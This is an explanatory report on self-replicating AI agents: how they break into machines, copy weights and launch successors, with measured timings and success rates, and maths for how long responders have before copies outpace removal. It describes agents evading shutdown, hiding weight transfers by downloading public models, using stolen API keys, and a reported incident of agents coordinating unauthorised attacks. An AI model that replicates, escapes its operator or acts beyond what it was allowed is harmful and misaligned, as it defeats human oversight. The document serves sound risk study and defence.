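# How much time people have to stop self-replicating AI agents

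## What self-replicating agents are and what an intervention window is

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that can start working copies of itself without a person's help. The copies can do the same, so their number can double repeatedly, as it can with a computer worm. People who want to stop this growth need time to notice that something is wrong, agree on a response and begin it, and the number of agents keeps rising in the meantime.

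Researchers treat replication as part of a larger concern, loss of control. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use that term for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would take extreme effort or sacrifice, or be impossible. They list the ability to create and maintain copies among the capabilities that could lead to such scenarios, along with deception and evading oversight. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems had shown this ability only in certain laboratory settings and were still far from doing so robustly.

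### Agents, weights and copies

An *agent* here is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so that it carries out a task without step-by-step instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, divides each pass through the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. For example, a program is an agent if, when told to fix a bug, it reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, whereas a chatbot that answers one question and waits is not.

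The *weights* are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. The file for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models used in the replication experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), is about 119 gigabytes, so an ordinary external drive can hold several files of that size. The model runs inside a harness, which is conventional software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in.

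Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run these "open-weight" models. Others keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an API key, a long password that identifies the paying customer. This difference matters a lot when someone wants to switch an agent off.

A *working copy* is a newly running agent that can itself start further copies. A weights file on a disk does not qualify, and neither does a model that answers questions on a new server but has no harness for taking actions. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which applies the mathematics of animal populations to AI, similarly counts a new member of the population only when one more active system can help add others. Renting a machine or restarting a process does not add a member, and a controller and its internal sub-agents count as one if they act as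 one system. The paper also subtracts agents that exhaust their computing budgets, lose access to their machines, or are found and shut down by responders. The population grows only while agents are added faster than they are lost.

A *fleet* is a set of agents run by one operator who controls their machines, accounts and credentials. An *uncontrolled population* is a set of agents that no person or organisation has authority over. The distinction does not depend on size. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, and these were a fleet because OpenAI controlled them.

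### Three ways the number grows

The most ordinary kind of growth is spawning, in which agents start more agents inside their operator's own systems. For example, a coding agent might split a job into six parts and launch a helper for each. The operator provided the machines and credentials, so it can stop the agents by ending their processes, cancelling the credentials or closing the account.

An operator who can shut agents down may still fail to do so. Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent, but its sub-agents keep running because they never received a stop signal. The operator could stop those sub-agents but doesn't know they are still running.

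The population can also grow without any new agent starting up. One agent finds a forbidden shortcut and tells others, and agents already running on approved work join in. Crawley and Tanaka count this recruitment as an addition to the population. Their example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents used a message board they had built to coordinate unauthorised attacks. Because recruitment copies no weights and needs no new machine, a dashboard's count of running agents can stay flat while the number working on the unauthorised task rises.

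The operator of a recruited agent can still shut it down. If one company runs all the recruited agents, it can stop them all, although this also halts their legitimate work. When several companies run them, each can stop only its own. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that every organisation that enters a shared environment gives up the ability to control all of it alone.

Installation is the kind of growth that most people picture when they hear "self-replication". An agent breaks into or pays for a machine outside its operator's systems and puts a working copy there. According to Crawley and Tanaka, agents could do this by stealing API keys and running more agents on them, breaking into other people's computers and downloading an open-weight model there, or copying their own weights out of the developer's systems and running them on outside servers.

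Who can shut an agent down depends on which of these routes it took. An agent using a stolen API key still runs on the model developer's servers, and the developer can cancel the key. A rented server belongs to a cloud company, which can close the account once it identifies the customer as an agent. A hijacked server belongs to someone who probably doesn't know an agent is running on it. If the model's weights are public or have leaked, the developer has no key to cancel. Air and colleagues write that "there is no single off switch" for agents that have left their original infrastructure. It may be more exact to say that there are many off switches, one for each machine or account, and that most of the people who control them don't know they do.

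One episode can include all of these. Agents in a fleet might spawn helpers, then recruit their neighbours, and then install something outside. Only the last step takes them beyond their operator's reach.

### METR's threat model and what developers did with it

Safety researchers were thinking about installation from early on. In July 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Pan, Dai and colleagues recount its steps in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). The agent first makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime. It then buys computing power, installs copies of itself there, and adapts to obstacles. METR said explicitly that the agent need not be able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. Early test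 tasks were correspondingly modest. One was to get GPT-J, a small open model, running on a rented server.

METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with "The Rogue Replication Threat Model", which Air and colleagues credit with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Rogue replication can begin only once a model's weights are outside its developer's control, whether because the developer published them, a thief stole them or an agent copied them out. Grey and Segerie (2025) draw on METR's account in *The AI Risk Spectrum* to describe the cycle that follows. The agents earn money to fund themselves, acquire more computing resources, install and maintain copies on the new systems, and adapt when security measures change. Each copy that completes the cycle can repeat it, so a single leak could lead to a large population of agents.

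Grey and Segerie argue that monitoring API calls and shutting down servers no longer work as safeguards once a model replicates reliably. They also argue that the population will become harder to remove over time, even if no agent plans it, because copies that hide better or earn more will outlast the others. Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for institutional reasons. No party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere on the open internet, and the organisation that deployed the agents had to take most of its available measures beforehand, such as capping spending and the number of agents.

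The pessimistic conclusion holds only for a population that is already large, dispersed and hidden. If eight copies run on eight rented servers, switching off those servers stops them. A great deal therefore depends on how long the agents take to become numerous, spread out and hard to find.

In 2025, AI agents still seemed some way from being able to replicate on their own. Grey and Segerie cite an estimate that autonomous replication would require completing tasks that take a person weeks, while GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take about two and a quarter hours only half the time. Air and colleagues cite a doubling of task length roughly every four months, and at that rate two and a quarter hours would become a 40-hour working week in about sixteen months. Some ways of replicating also avoid the hard steps. Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably pass the identity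 checks that cloud companies require, but an agent that breaks into a server doesn't have to pass an identity check or pay for anything. Air and colleagues had open-weight models break into deliberately weak targets in the laboratory.

Institutions still focused on other work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, describes work on industry-wide risk from loss of control, on autonomous capabilities and the automation of AI research, and on automated monitoring of AI behaviour. Replication is at most one part of this work.

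The change went further in the developers' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities AI companies test for and the safeguards that follow. Anthropic at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for "ASL-3", a stricter tier of safeguards. It interpreted the term broadly, and Pan and colleagues quote its interest in whether a model could accumulate resources, exploit software vulnerabilities, deceive people and survive without human intervention. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic downgraded replication in 2024 to a "checkpoint" that does not by itself require ASL-3, then removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy, in 2026. OpenAI moved replication from a tracked category to a research category in 2025, so a worrying result no longer holds up a release.

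How much was lost is debatable. A model that can replicate by breaking into servers would probably cross a developer's thresholds for cyberattack capability anyway. But those thresholds measure a model's skill, not how fast a population of agents multiplies.

Other testers kept treating replication as a separate subject. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives it its own chapter, with a new test in which an agent must keep a service available while an automatic process keeps scaling it down. The UK's AI Security Institute also evaluates replication, and Air and colleagues report that it has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose. This is somewhat reassuring about agents acting on their own initiative, but less so about people, who can instruct an agent to replicate, as Air and colleagues did.

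### The intervention window

The *intervention window* is the time from the first unauthorised copy to the moment when the available means can no longer stop growth. Its length depends on how fast the agents multiply and on the responders' *removal capacity*, which is the number of copies they can disable per hour. The *response time* is how long people need to detect the problem, decide what to do and start doing it. If the response time is longer than the window, even a well-executed response comes too late.

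Detection time is counted from the first unauthorised copy, not from the first alarm, so some of it always passes before anyone knows about the copy. Air and colleagues mention several visible signs, including large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors (the chips that run AI models), new model servers and network scanning. However, most of these are routine at a company that works with AI.

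The decision stage lasts from when people know about a self-replicating agent until they commit to a response. They have to work out whether it is an intrusion or a colleague's experiment, who has the authority to stop it, and what else would shut down with it. These questions take longest to answer when a shutdown would be costly, as when recruited agents are also doing paid work.

Acting against a fleet may take a single command, but acting against agents on other people's machines starts with identifying the owners and persuading them to do something. The response time ends when this work starts, but removal also takes time, and the remaining copies keep multiplying until it is finished.

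Suppose an agent at a small software firm installs a copy of itself on an outside server at midnight, and the number of agents then doubles every hour. Hourly doubling is a fairly slow assumption, since Air and colleagues put one replication at 30 to 60 minutes. The firm's engineers need one hour to decide and get started, and can then disable twenty copies an hour.

In one scenario, an engineer notices an odd file transfer at three o'clock, when the agents have doubled three times and there are eight of them. She wakes her manager, and they argue until four before they start removing agents. There are now sixteen. They can remove twenty an hour, which is faster than sixteen agents can replicate, and the last one is gone soon after five.

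In the other version, nobody is on shift, so the same engineer doesn't see the transfer until she comes in at ten. By then the agents have doubled ten times, to 1,024. She and her manager respond as quickly as before, but when they start removing agents at eleven, there are 2,048. While they remove the first twenty, about two thousand more appear.

The intervention window in this story closed shortly before five in the morning, at around thirty agents, when new copies began to appear faster than the engineers could have removed them. If the engineers had started removing agents at five, the number of agents would still have grown, but so slowly that they might not have noticed for a while.

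The story favors the agents by assuming that every copy works and hardware never runs out. It also assumes they run on outside machines. If all 1,024 agents had been running in the firm's own cloud account, the engineer could have closed it as easily at ten o'clock as at three, though by ten the bill would have been larger and there might have been more damage to clean up.

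## How an agent makes a working copy, and how long that takes

An agent has to complete five stages to install a working copy on an outside machine. It must reach the machine, gain the right to run programs there, get the model's weights onto it, start the model, and launch a new agent that can begin the cycle again. The pace depends mostly on how much data has to cross the network and how much text the model has to generate, because an agent reasons and issues commands by generating text. One cycle took less than an hour in 2026 on servers with powerful graphics processors, while a single stage could take days on cheap television boxes.

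### Early tests skipped the break-in

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University instructed two open-weight models to copy themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's Llama model produced a separate running copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model in nine of ten. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, points out that the copies ran on a separate filesystem and that the statistics had gaps. Ten trials is also a very small sample, since five successes would be unsurprising for a model whose true success rate was anywhere between about 20% and 80%.

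The Fudan group's follow-up in 2025 reached a 70% success rate with a smaller Qwen model. According to Air and colleagues, that model already had access to the machine it copied itself to. These studies therefore provide evidence about moving and starting a model, but not about gaining access to a machine.

Black, Stickland and colleagues (2025) instead tested the steps of the cycle separately. Their test suite, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, replicating onto new machines, and staying there. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the project, reported that models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud company's website,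 but struggled to replicate onto it.

As the Institute acknowledged, these tests are better at ruling replication out than at establishing it. A model that can't do the individual steps probably can't replicate, but one that can do each step may still fail to do them all in a row. If eight steps each succeed independently 90% of the time, all eight will succeed in the same run only 43% of the time. According to Air and colleagues, the success rate the Institute measured rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, so by then it made sense to test the whole sequence.

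### Reaching a machine and getting in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told an agent to break into a second server, find login details there, and use them to install a model and its harness. The second server ran a website with one planted weakness. The experiments used four types of weakness that are common in real web software, but the examples were easy, and the servers had no firewall or intrusion detection. The websites also stored login details in places where real ones rarely keep them.

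The agent didn't have to search for a target either, because its instructions named one. Air and colleagues think that this search is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Few servers on the internet have suitable graphics processors, and an agent would need to find one that it could reach and break into.

The open-weight models in the experiment copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't, because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Their scores therefore measure how well they install another developer's model.

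| Model | Took full control of the server | Got the weights onto it | Left a model that answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

GPT-5.4 left a responding model in 33% of runs, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did. All these percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task, and some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in about 15% of all its runs.

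The Claude models' success at breaking in hardly changed, but they got better at the installation. Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the server every time and then failed to install the copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 could usually complete both steps.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told the Guardian that such test environments are often "like soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he says the outcome might look much less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. His comments are a good reason not to read anything into the 97% to 100% figures for breaking in. The installation figures are somewhat more reliable, because an agent that got into a well-equipped server would face much the same work there, provided nobody noticed it.

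In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto supervised the project. The agent had no map or list of weaknesses, so it had to find machines and their weaknesses itself. It ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. Over 15 seven-day trials, the agent and its copies spread to an average of 20.4 machines.

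The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model for scouting, planning and writing attack code. The longest line of descent in each trial averaged 5.1 generations, so a generation on that line took at most about 33 hours on average. The number of infected machines also rose roughly linearly at first, whereas growth would have accelerated if every copy had reliably made another.

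The agent correctly identified the weakness in 82% of attempts but took control of the machine in only 44%, usually because its attack code contained errors. When an attempt failed, other copies tried again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, five attempts per machine would be enough to take control of about 95% of machines. But after a week the worm had not taken control of about ten of the 33 machines, so some must have been much harder than others.

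Guan and colleagues made the network easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, and no software was actively defending them. But they left out any attempt by the worm to hide, and they used a model far from the best available. They expect the five days to shrink as models and hardware improve.

The worm could also exploit weaknesses that became public after its model's training ended. The researchers set up three machines with such weaknesses and gave the worm access to published information about them. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

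### Moving the weights

Once the agent has access to another machine, the time it takes to copy the weights depends on their size and the speed of the connection. The 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take about 16 minutes to transfer at a constant one gigabit per second. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, they take more than 13 hours.

Claude Opus 4 usually failed at this stage. It found the weights in 35 runs but copied them to the other server in only eight. For the open-weight models that reached the installation phase, Air and colleagues attribute failures mostly to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Both problems look fixable with better harnesses, and the researchers had not tuned theirs for the task.

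In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the first server. Nobody had suggested this, but the agent had worked out that the model was publicly available there. Downloading avoids a large transfer between two machines that may have no normal reason to exchange data, and a download of a popular public model looks much like any other user's.

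O'Reilly's second objection is that an intruder sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would almost certainly get caught. He is probably right about ordinary office networks. But agents can run a large model only on machines with powerful graphics processors, and these tend to belong to organisations that routinely move large models around, where the transfer might not stand out.

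### Starting the model

The agent then has to install the software that runs the model and fit the model into the machine's memory. In the Palisade experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 started a model server in 26 runs, but the model answered requests in only six. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights to another machine in 27 runs and had a working model at the end of 16. Guan and colleagues tested this step separately, and their worm set up its own model on a machine with a graphics processor in 22 of 32 attempts.

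A model's hardware requirements limit which machines can run a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors, while Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single, older A100. Most devices on the internet have neither type of processor.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, studied what an agent could do with those other devices and published *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating Without Access to a Datacenter* on 12 October 2026. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and connected them. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4 26B A4B, an open-weight model from Google, so they split the model across all 15.

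The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, according to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investor newsletter. A token is a word or part of one, so a twenty-word sentence takes about a minute at this speed.

Set-up is very slow at that speed. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the study, says that preparing the smaller model to run took 28 to 51 hours, and preparing the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. At 0.39 tokens per second, 71 to 150 hours is enough to generate roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, which seems a plausible amount of text for an agent troubleshooting unfamiliar hardware. If so, the delay comes mainly from slow text generation, and an agent producing 50 tokens per second could do the same work in about 30 to 70 minutes.

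The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware Anthropic tried, and it succeeded more often when earlier instances left it notes. This range of hardware arguably matters more than the speed of the television boxes, because until now somebody had to adapt malware to each new kind of device.

### Launching the next agent

The success rates in the Palisade table count models that answered requests, which is one step short of a working copy. When Air and colleagues also required the agent to launch its successor, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

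They also saved successful copies and tested whether those copies could attack further servers. About 9% of attempts succeeded at the second server and 6% at the third. With the 19% success rate at the first server, the chance that three successive agents each succeed on their first try is roughly one in a thousand. A real agent could try more than once, as the copies in Guan's network did.

Refusals can also stop the chain of copies, because each new copy has to follow the instructions it inherits. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third server, but in none of 114 runs at the second. Refusals this inconsistent are a poor safeguard, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

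An agent that copies another model's weights has a further problem, because the new agent may be worse at replicating. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but the agents it created ran on Qwen, which has a much lower success rate. A population that began this way would soon depend on the weaker model, unless the original Claude agent kept running and made most of the copies itself. The 33% success rate for Qwen3.6-27B is more worrying than the identical rate for GPT-5.4 because Qwen3.6-27B installed its own weights.

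It was also the model that Air and colleagues used for their best-known demonstration. They started one agent on a server in Canada with a single prompt. The agent broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy then spread to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment. They had set up each server beforehand so that the agent could find the next one. This was a single completed run, so it doesn't give a success rate.

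Guan and his colleagues also had trouble with launching. Their model kept making mistakes when installing its own software, so they wrote tools that handled most of the procedure. With these tools, the worm launched a new agent on 88% of the machines it controlled. The model still had to step in when an installation failed, for instance because a machine lacked some software or denied it permission.

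### Copying only the text files

An agent can copy itself without copying the model's weights if the new agent sends its requests to a model that is already running somewhere else. It then copies only its harness code, instructions and notes, which might come to a few megabytes. Ten megabytes would take four seconds to send over the 20-megabit home connection.

Of the 33 machines in Guan's network, 28 had no graphics processor and could host only copies of this kind. Agents on those machines could send their requests to infected machines that had one. This also weakens O'Reilly's point about noise, because only a few machines in such a network ever need to receive the weights.

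The agents could also use a stolen API key to reach a commercial model. They would then have a much more capable model and wouldn't need to find any graphics processors. But the provider can refuse or limit their requests, or cancel the key.

Guan and colleagues kept commercial models out of their worm to show that it could spread without them. They note that a later worm could use stolen API keys as well as its own hardware. Cancelling the keys would slow such a worm but not stop it. In NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, of Anthropic's red team, describe slow replicators on household devices as an early sign of faster ones that can break into better-protected machines or steal API keys effectively.

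None of these experiments timed a full cycle for agents that copy only their text files and rely on a commercial model. Finding and breaking into a machine would take as long as before, so the few seconds for the transfer are a lower limit on the full cycle. If an agent already has valid login details for many machines, the cycle might not take much longer than the transfer.

### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

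The television boxes showed that a model could run on cheap devices. To test whether one could spread between them, Anthropic built a separate network of eight emulated Android devices that required no password or other check for access. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, completed the cycle there. It is too large to run on the devices itself, so it installed a smaller model on them. Banyan Hill reports that the spread reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

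Anthropic has not shown a small model carrying out every step. In its tests, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports. Anthropic estimates that small models could reach the required level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such models to have a "doubling time of days".

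NDTV describes the forecast as a rough projection that small models could match the needed level by the end of the year. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times says they would be able to replicate autonomously by then. That is a stronger claim, because a model can reach the level a simplified test requires and still fail in a real house, where devices may have passwords and be switched off at night.

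Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to arrive. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he calls the break-in in Anthropic's demonstration trivial and objects to calling a model "self-replicating" when it runs in pieces on many devices. He thinks a real AI botnet (a network of hijacked devices) would more likely install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere.

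Bailey also disputes how much is new. The Mirai botnet of 2016 already ran on many kinds of routers and cameras, although its makers had to adapt the code for each kind of chip. AI could take over that work, which would make attacks cheaper. "It's not going to do new stuff," he told Engadget. But automating that work may matter a great deal for how much time people have, because a botnet that needs new code for unfamiliar devices is sometimes limited by how fast its makers can write it.

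Anthropic filed to go public soon after the study came out, and Engadget asks whether the warning was marketing. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, thinks it's more likely that AI companies are worried about each other's recklessness. He would have picked the summer of 2027 as the time to be really worried, which differs from Anthropic's estimate by only about half a year. He allows that Anthropic's staff may know more than he does.

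A population of agents that arrives early would not necessarily be powerful, either. According to Volný, Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, which hijacked similar television boxes, could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s. In the Palisade experiments, 40 H100s would have run twenty copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

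In the weeks after the study, people offered more opinions but no demonstration, though the forecast runs until the end of December. On 23 October, Arab48's *"أنثروبيك" تحذّر من ديدان ذكاء اصطناعي قادرة على الانتشار عبر الأجهزة الذكية* (2026) still described the threat as unproven on real household devices. It also quoted Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta and worries that some people in cybersecurity aren't taking such risks seriously enough.

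### Measured and estimated times

The times differ so much partly because each experiment took a different stage for granted.

| What the time covers | Time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with weights, Air and colleagues | 30 to 60 minutes, measured | A server with suitable graphics processors, a planted weakness, a known target and no defences |
| Three hops in a row, Air and colleagues | 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop, measured once | The same, with the route to each next server set up beforehand |
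| Spread to half of 33 machines, Guan and colleagues | About five days, measured | A weakness in every machine, no active defences, and a shared pool of processors already running the model |
| One generation of the same worm | At most about 33 hours, calculated from the average trial | The same, counting only the longest line of descent |
| Preparing a small model on cheap devices, Anthropic, as reported by Volný | 28 to 51 hours | Access to the device; covers only one stage of the cycle |
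| Preparing a larger model on cheap devices, Anthropic, as reported by Volný | 71 to 150 hours | The same, with the model split across many devices |
| Doubling of a population on household devices, Anthropic, as reported by NDTV | Days, estimated | Small models that can complete the whole cycle, and devices that stay poorly protected |
| Transfer of an agent's text files alone | About four seconds, calculated | Ten megabytes over a 20-megabit connection, access to the machine, and a model elsewhere that keeps answering |

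## How the doubling time sets the time available

The time responders have depends most on how fast the copies double, but also on how many there are at the start and how many responders can remove per hour. This calculation applies to agents on outside machines, where responders must deal with copies one at a time. An operator who can stop a whole fleet by closing one account doesn't need it.

### Deriving the window

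Suppose a population starts with N₀ copies and doubles every Td hours. After t hours, the number of copies is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/Td)

Such a population grows at a rate proportional to its size. The growth rate per copy is r = ln 2 / Td, where Td is the doubling time and ln 2 is about 0.693. If the doubling time is one hour, 100 copies at first produce about 69 new ones an hour. The population reaches 200 by the end of the hour because the new copies start copying too.

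New copies therefore appear at a rate of rN an hour. Responders who remove c copies an hour can shrink the population only while c is larger than rN. The largest population they can still beat is

Nc = c / r

and the time the population takes to reach that size is the intervention window:

window = Td × log₂(Nc / N₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from the starting number to Nc. At the software firm, engineers could remove twenty agents an hour and the number of agents doubled every hour, so Nc is 20 / 0.693, or about 29. One agent becomes 29 after 4.85 doublings, or 4.85 hours, so the window that opened at midnight closed at about 4:51 a.m.

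The response time has to be shorter than the window, and preferably much shorter. Responders who start when the population reaches Nc only hold it steady. If they start at a smaller population N, clearing it takes Td × log₂(Nc / (Nc − N)). That is one doubling time if they start at half of Nc, 3.3 doubling times at 90%, and 6.6 at 99%.

### One response team and three doubling times

The table below starts with one copy and a team that can remove 500 copies an hour, a rate assumed for illustration. In the last column, the team can remove 5,000 an hour.

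| Doubling time | Largest population 500 an hour can beat | Doublings before that | Window at 500 an hour | Window at 5,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | about 17,300 | 14.1 | about 14 days | about 17 days |
| 53 minutes | about 640 | 9.3 | about 8 hours | about 11 hours |
| 8.5 seconds | 1.7 | 0.8 | about 6.5 seconds | about 35 seconds |

The 8.5 seconds is roughly the doubling time of SQL Slammer, a computer worm that spread in 2003. At that speed, the team falls behind before the number of copies has doubled once.

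Increasing removal capacity tenfold adds about 3.3 doublings to the time available in every row, because log₂ 10 is about 3.3. Those doublings take more than three days if the agents double daily, but only 28 seconds if they double every 8.5 seconds.

The doubling time has a larger effect because it changes the window in two ways. If the agents in the middle row doubled every 26.5 minutes instead of every 53, each doubling would take half as long. The largest number of copies the team could still stop would also halve, which removes one doubling from the window. Together, these changes would cut the window by more than half, from 8.2 hours to 3.7.

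Slowing those agents to one doubling every 106 minutes would extend the window to about 18 hours. The team would have to disable about 1.3 million copies an hour to gain as much time by removal alone. If responders can slow copying, for example by blocking downloads of a model's weights, that is probably a better use of their first hour than removing copies faster.

Air and colleagues argue that agents replicating every 30 to 60 minutes produce copies faster than people can find and neutralise them. They cite a figure from the security company Mandiant that businesses take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If the agents doubled every 24 hours, a team that took ten days to notice would face 1,024 copies and still have about four days to decide on a response and begin it. If they doubled every 53 minutes, the team would notice more than nine days too late. But the ten-day median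 covers ordinary intrusions, and an agent that moves 119 gigabytes to another machine might attract attention sooner.

### Palisade's simulator

The 53-minute doubling time in the table comes from a public simulator that Palisade Research built to extend its laboratory results. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the replication times and success rates that Palisade measured, lets every copy make further copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve simulated hours. Going from one copy to 13,000 takes about 13.7 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes.

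These numbers are reasonably consistent with each other. If every agent makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,000 agents after sixteen rounds, or twelve hours.

Palisade calls the result an upper limit, because the agents in its experiments faced weak defences and did not have to search for targets. According to The Decoder, the researchers think hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. They don't expect these barriers to last, because AI models are quickly getting better at hacking.

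Another reason to treat the simulated total of 13,000 as too high is that it seems to require every copy to replicate about as well as Opus, but the copies that Opus installed ran on the weaker Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. If the original Opus agent keeps its 81% success rate and all the copies have Qwen's 19%, the same sixteen rounds produce about 65 copies. The population then doubles roughly every three hours, and a team that can remove 500 copies an hour has more than a day to act instead of eight hours.

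This correction may not apply for long. Air and colleagues expect open-weight models to keep improving at the task, and an open-weight model that matched Opus 4.6 could pass its full ability to every copy. The simulator's estimate fits that future model, on very easy targets, better than it fits anything available in May 2026.

Landymore, in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, quotes a warning from Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, that an AI which could copy itself to "thousands of computers around the world" would soon be impossible to shut down. Whether a team could still stop thousands of copies depends on how fast they multiply. The team in the table, which removes 500 copies an hour, could stop 5,000 that double daily, but not 1,000 that double every 53 minutes. If the copies run in many countries, as Ladish's warning suggests, the team will probably remove far fewer than 500 an hour.

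### What bends the curve

No population can double indefinitely. One that doubled every 53 minutes would pass eight billion copies in a little over 29 hours, and far fewer servers than that have suitable graphics processors. As the unoccupied machines run out, copies waste more of their attempts on machines that already run one.

The standard equation for this is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN × (1 − N/K)

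The left side is the number of copies added per hour. K is the largest number of copies that the suitable machines can hold, so N/K is the share of places already taken. When the agents hold 1% of the places, the growth rate per copy is 99% of its original value, and growth is hard to tell apart from exponential. The rate falls to half its original value when half the places are taken, and to zero when all of them are.

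A shortage of machines can let a team stop the population no matter when it starts. The population grows fastest when it has taken half of the K places where copies can run, adding rK/4 copies per hour. A team that can remove copies faster than this will eventually remove them all, which is possible whenever K is less than four times Nc. At 500 removals an hour, that limit is about 2,550 places for a doubling time of 53 minutes and about 69,000 for a doubling time of 24 hours.

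With more places than that, the shortage soon makes little difference. With 3,000 places and a doubling time of 53 minutes, the shortage adds about 56 minutes to the eight-hour window. With 10,000 places, it adds about 11 minutes, because the team loses control when the agents have taken only 7% of them. The agents' growth levels off a few hours later, when they already hold most of the machines.

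Even after growth flattens, the team has to repair machines as well as clear them, because each cleared machine becomes a free place for another copy. In the example with 10,000 places, if the team only removes copies, at 500 an hour, the population will settle at about 9,300. If it can also repair 500 machines an hour, it can deal with a full set of 10,000 in 20 hours, because the copies have nowhere new to go.

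A repair has to close every route the agents can use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* points out that fixing a limited set of flaws has been enough to interrupt traditional worms, but an AI worm can look for another weakness in the same machine. For example, if a machine's flaw has been repaired but its password has been stolen, agents can still use the password to spread to it.

The size of K is uncertain. Air and colleagues expect the small share of servers with suitable processors to grow as capable models shrink and organisations install more hardware. Household devices are far more numerous but far slower. According to CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication*, Anthropic's forecast of a doubling time of days applies to a set of devices that can reach one another.

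Suppose "days" means three days, and that the devices can hold 133,000 copies, which was Anthropic's estimate for a botnet the size of Kimwolf. The population would then never grow by more than about 320 copies an hour. A team that could remove 500 an hour could always stop it, while a team that could remove only 100 would have about 41 days before it lost control. Even 100 an hour may be optimistic when each copy runs on television boxes in other people's homes. Still, six weeks, unlike eight hours, is enough time for several companies and governments to talk to each other.

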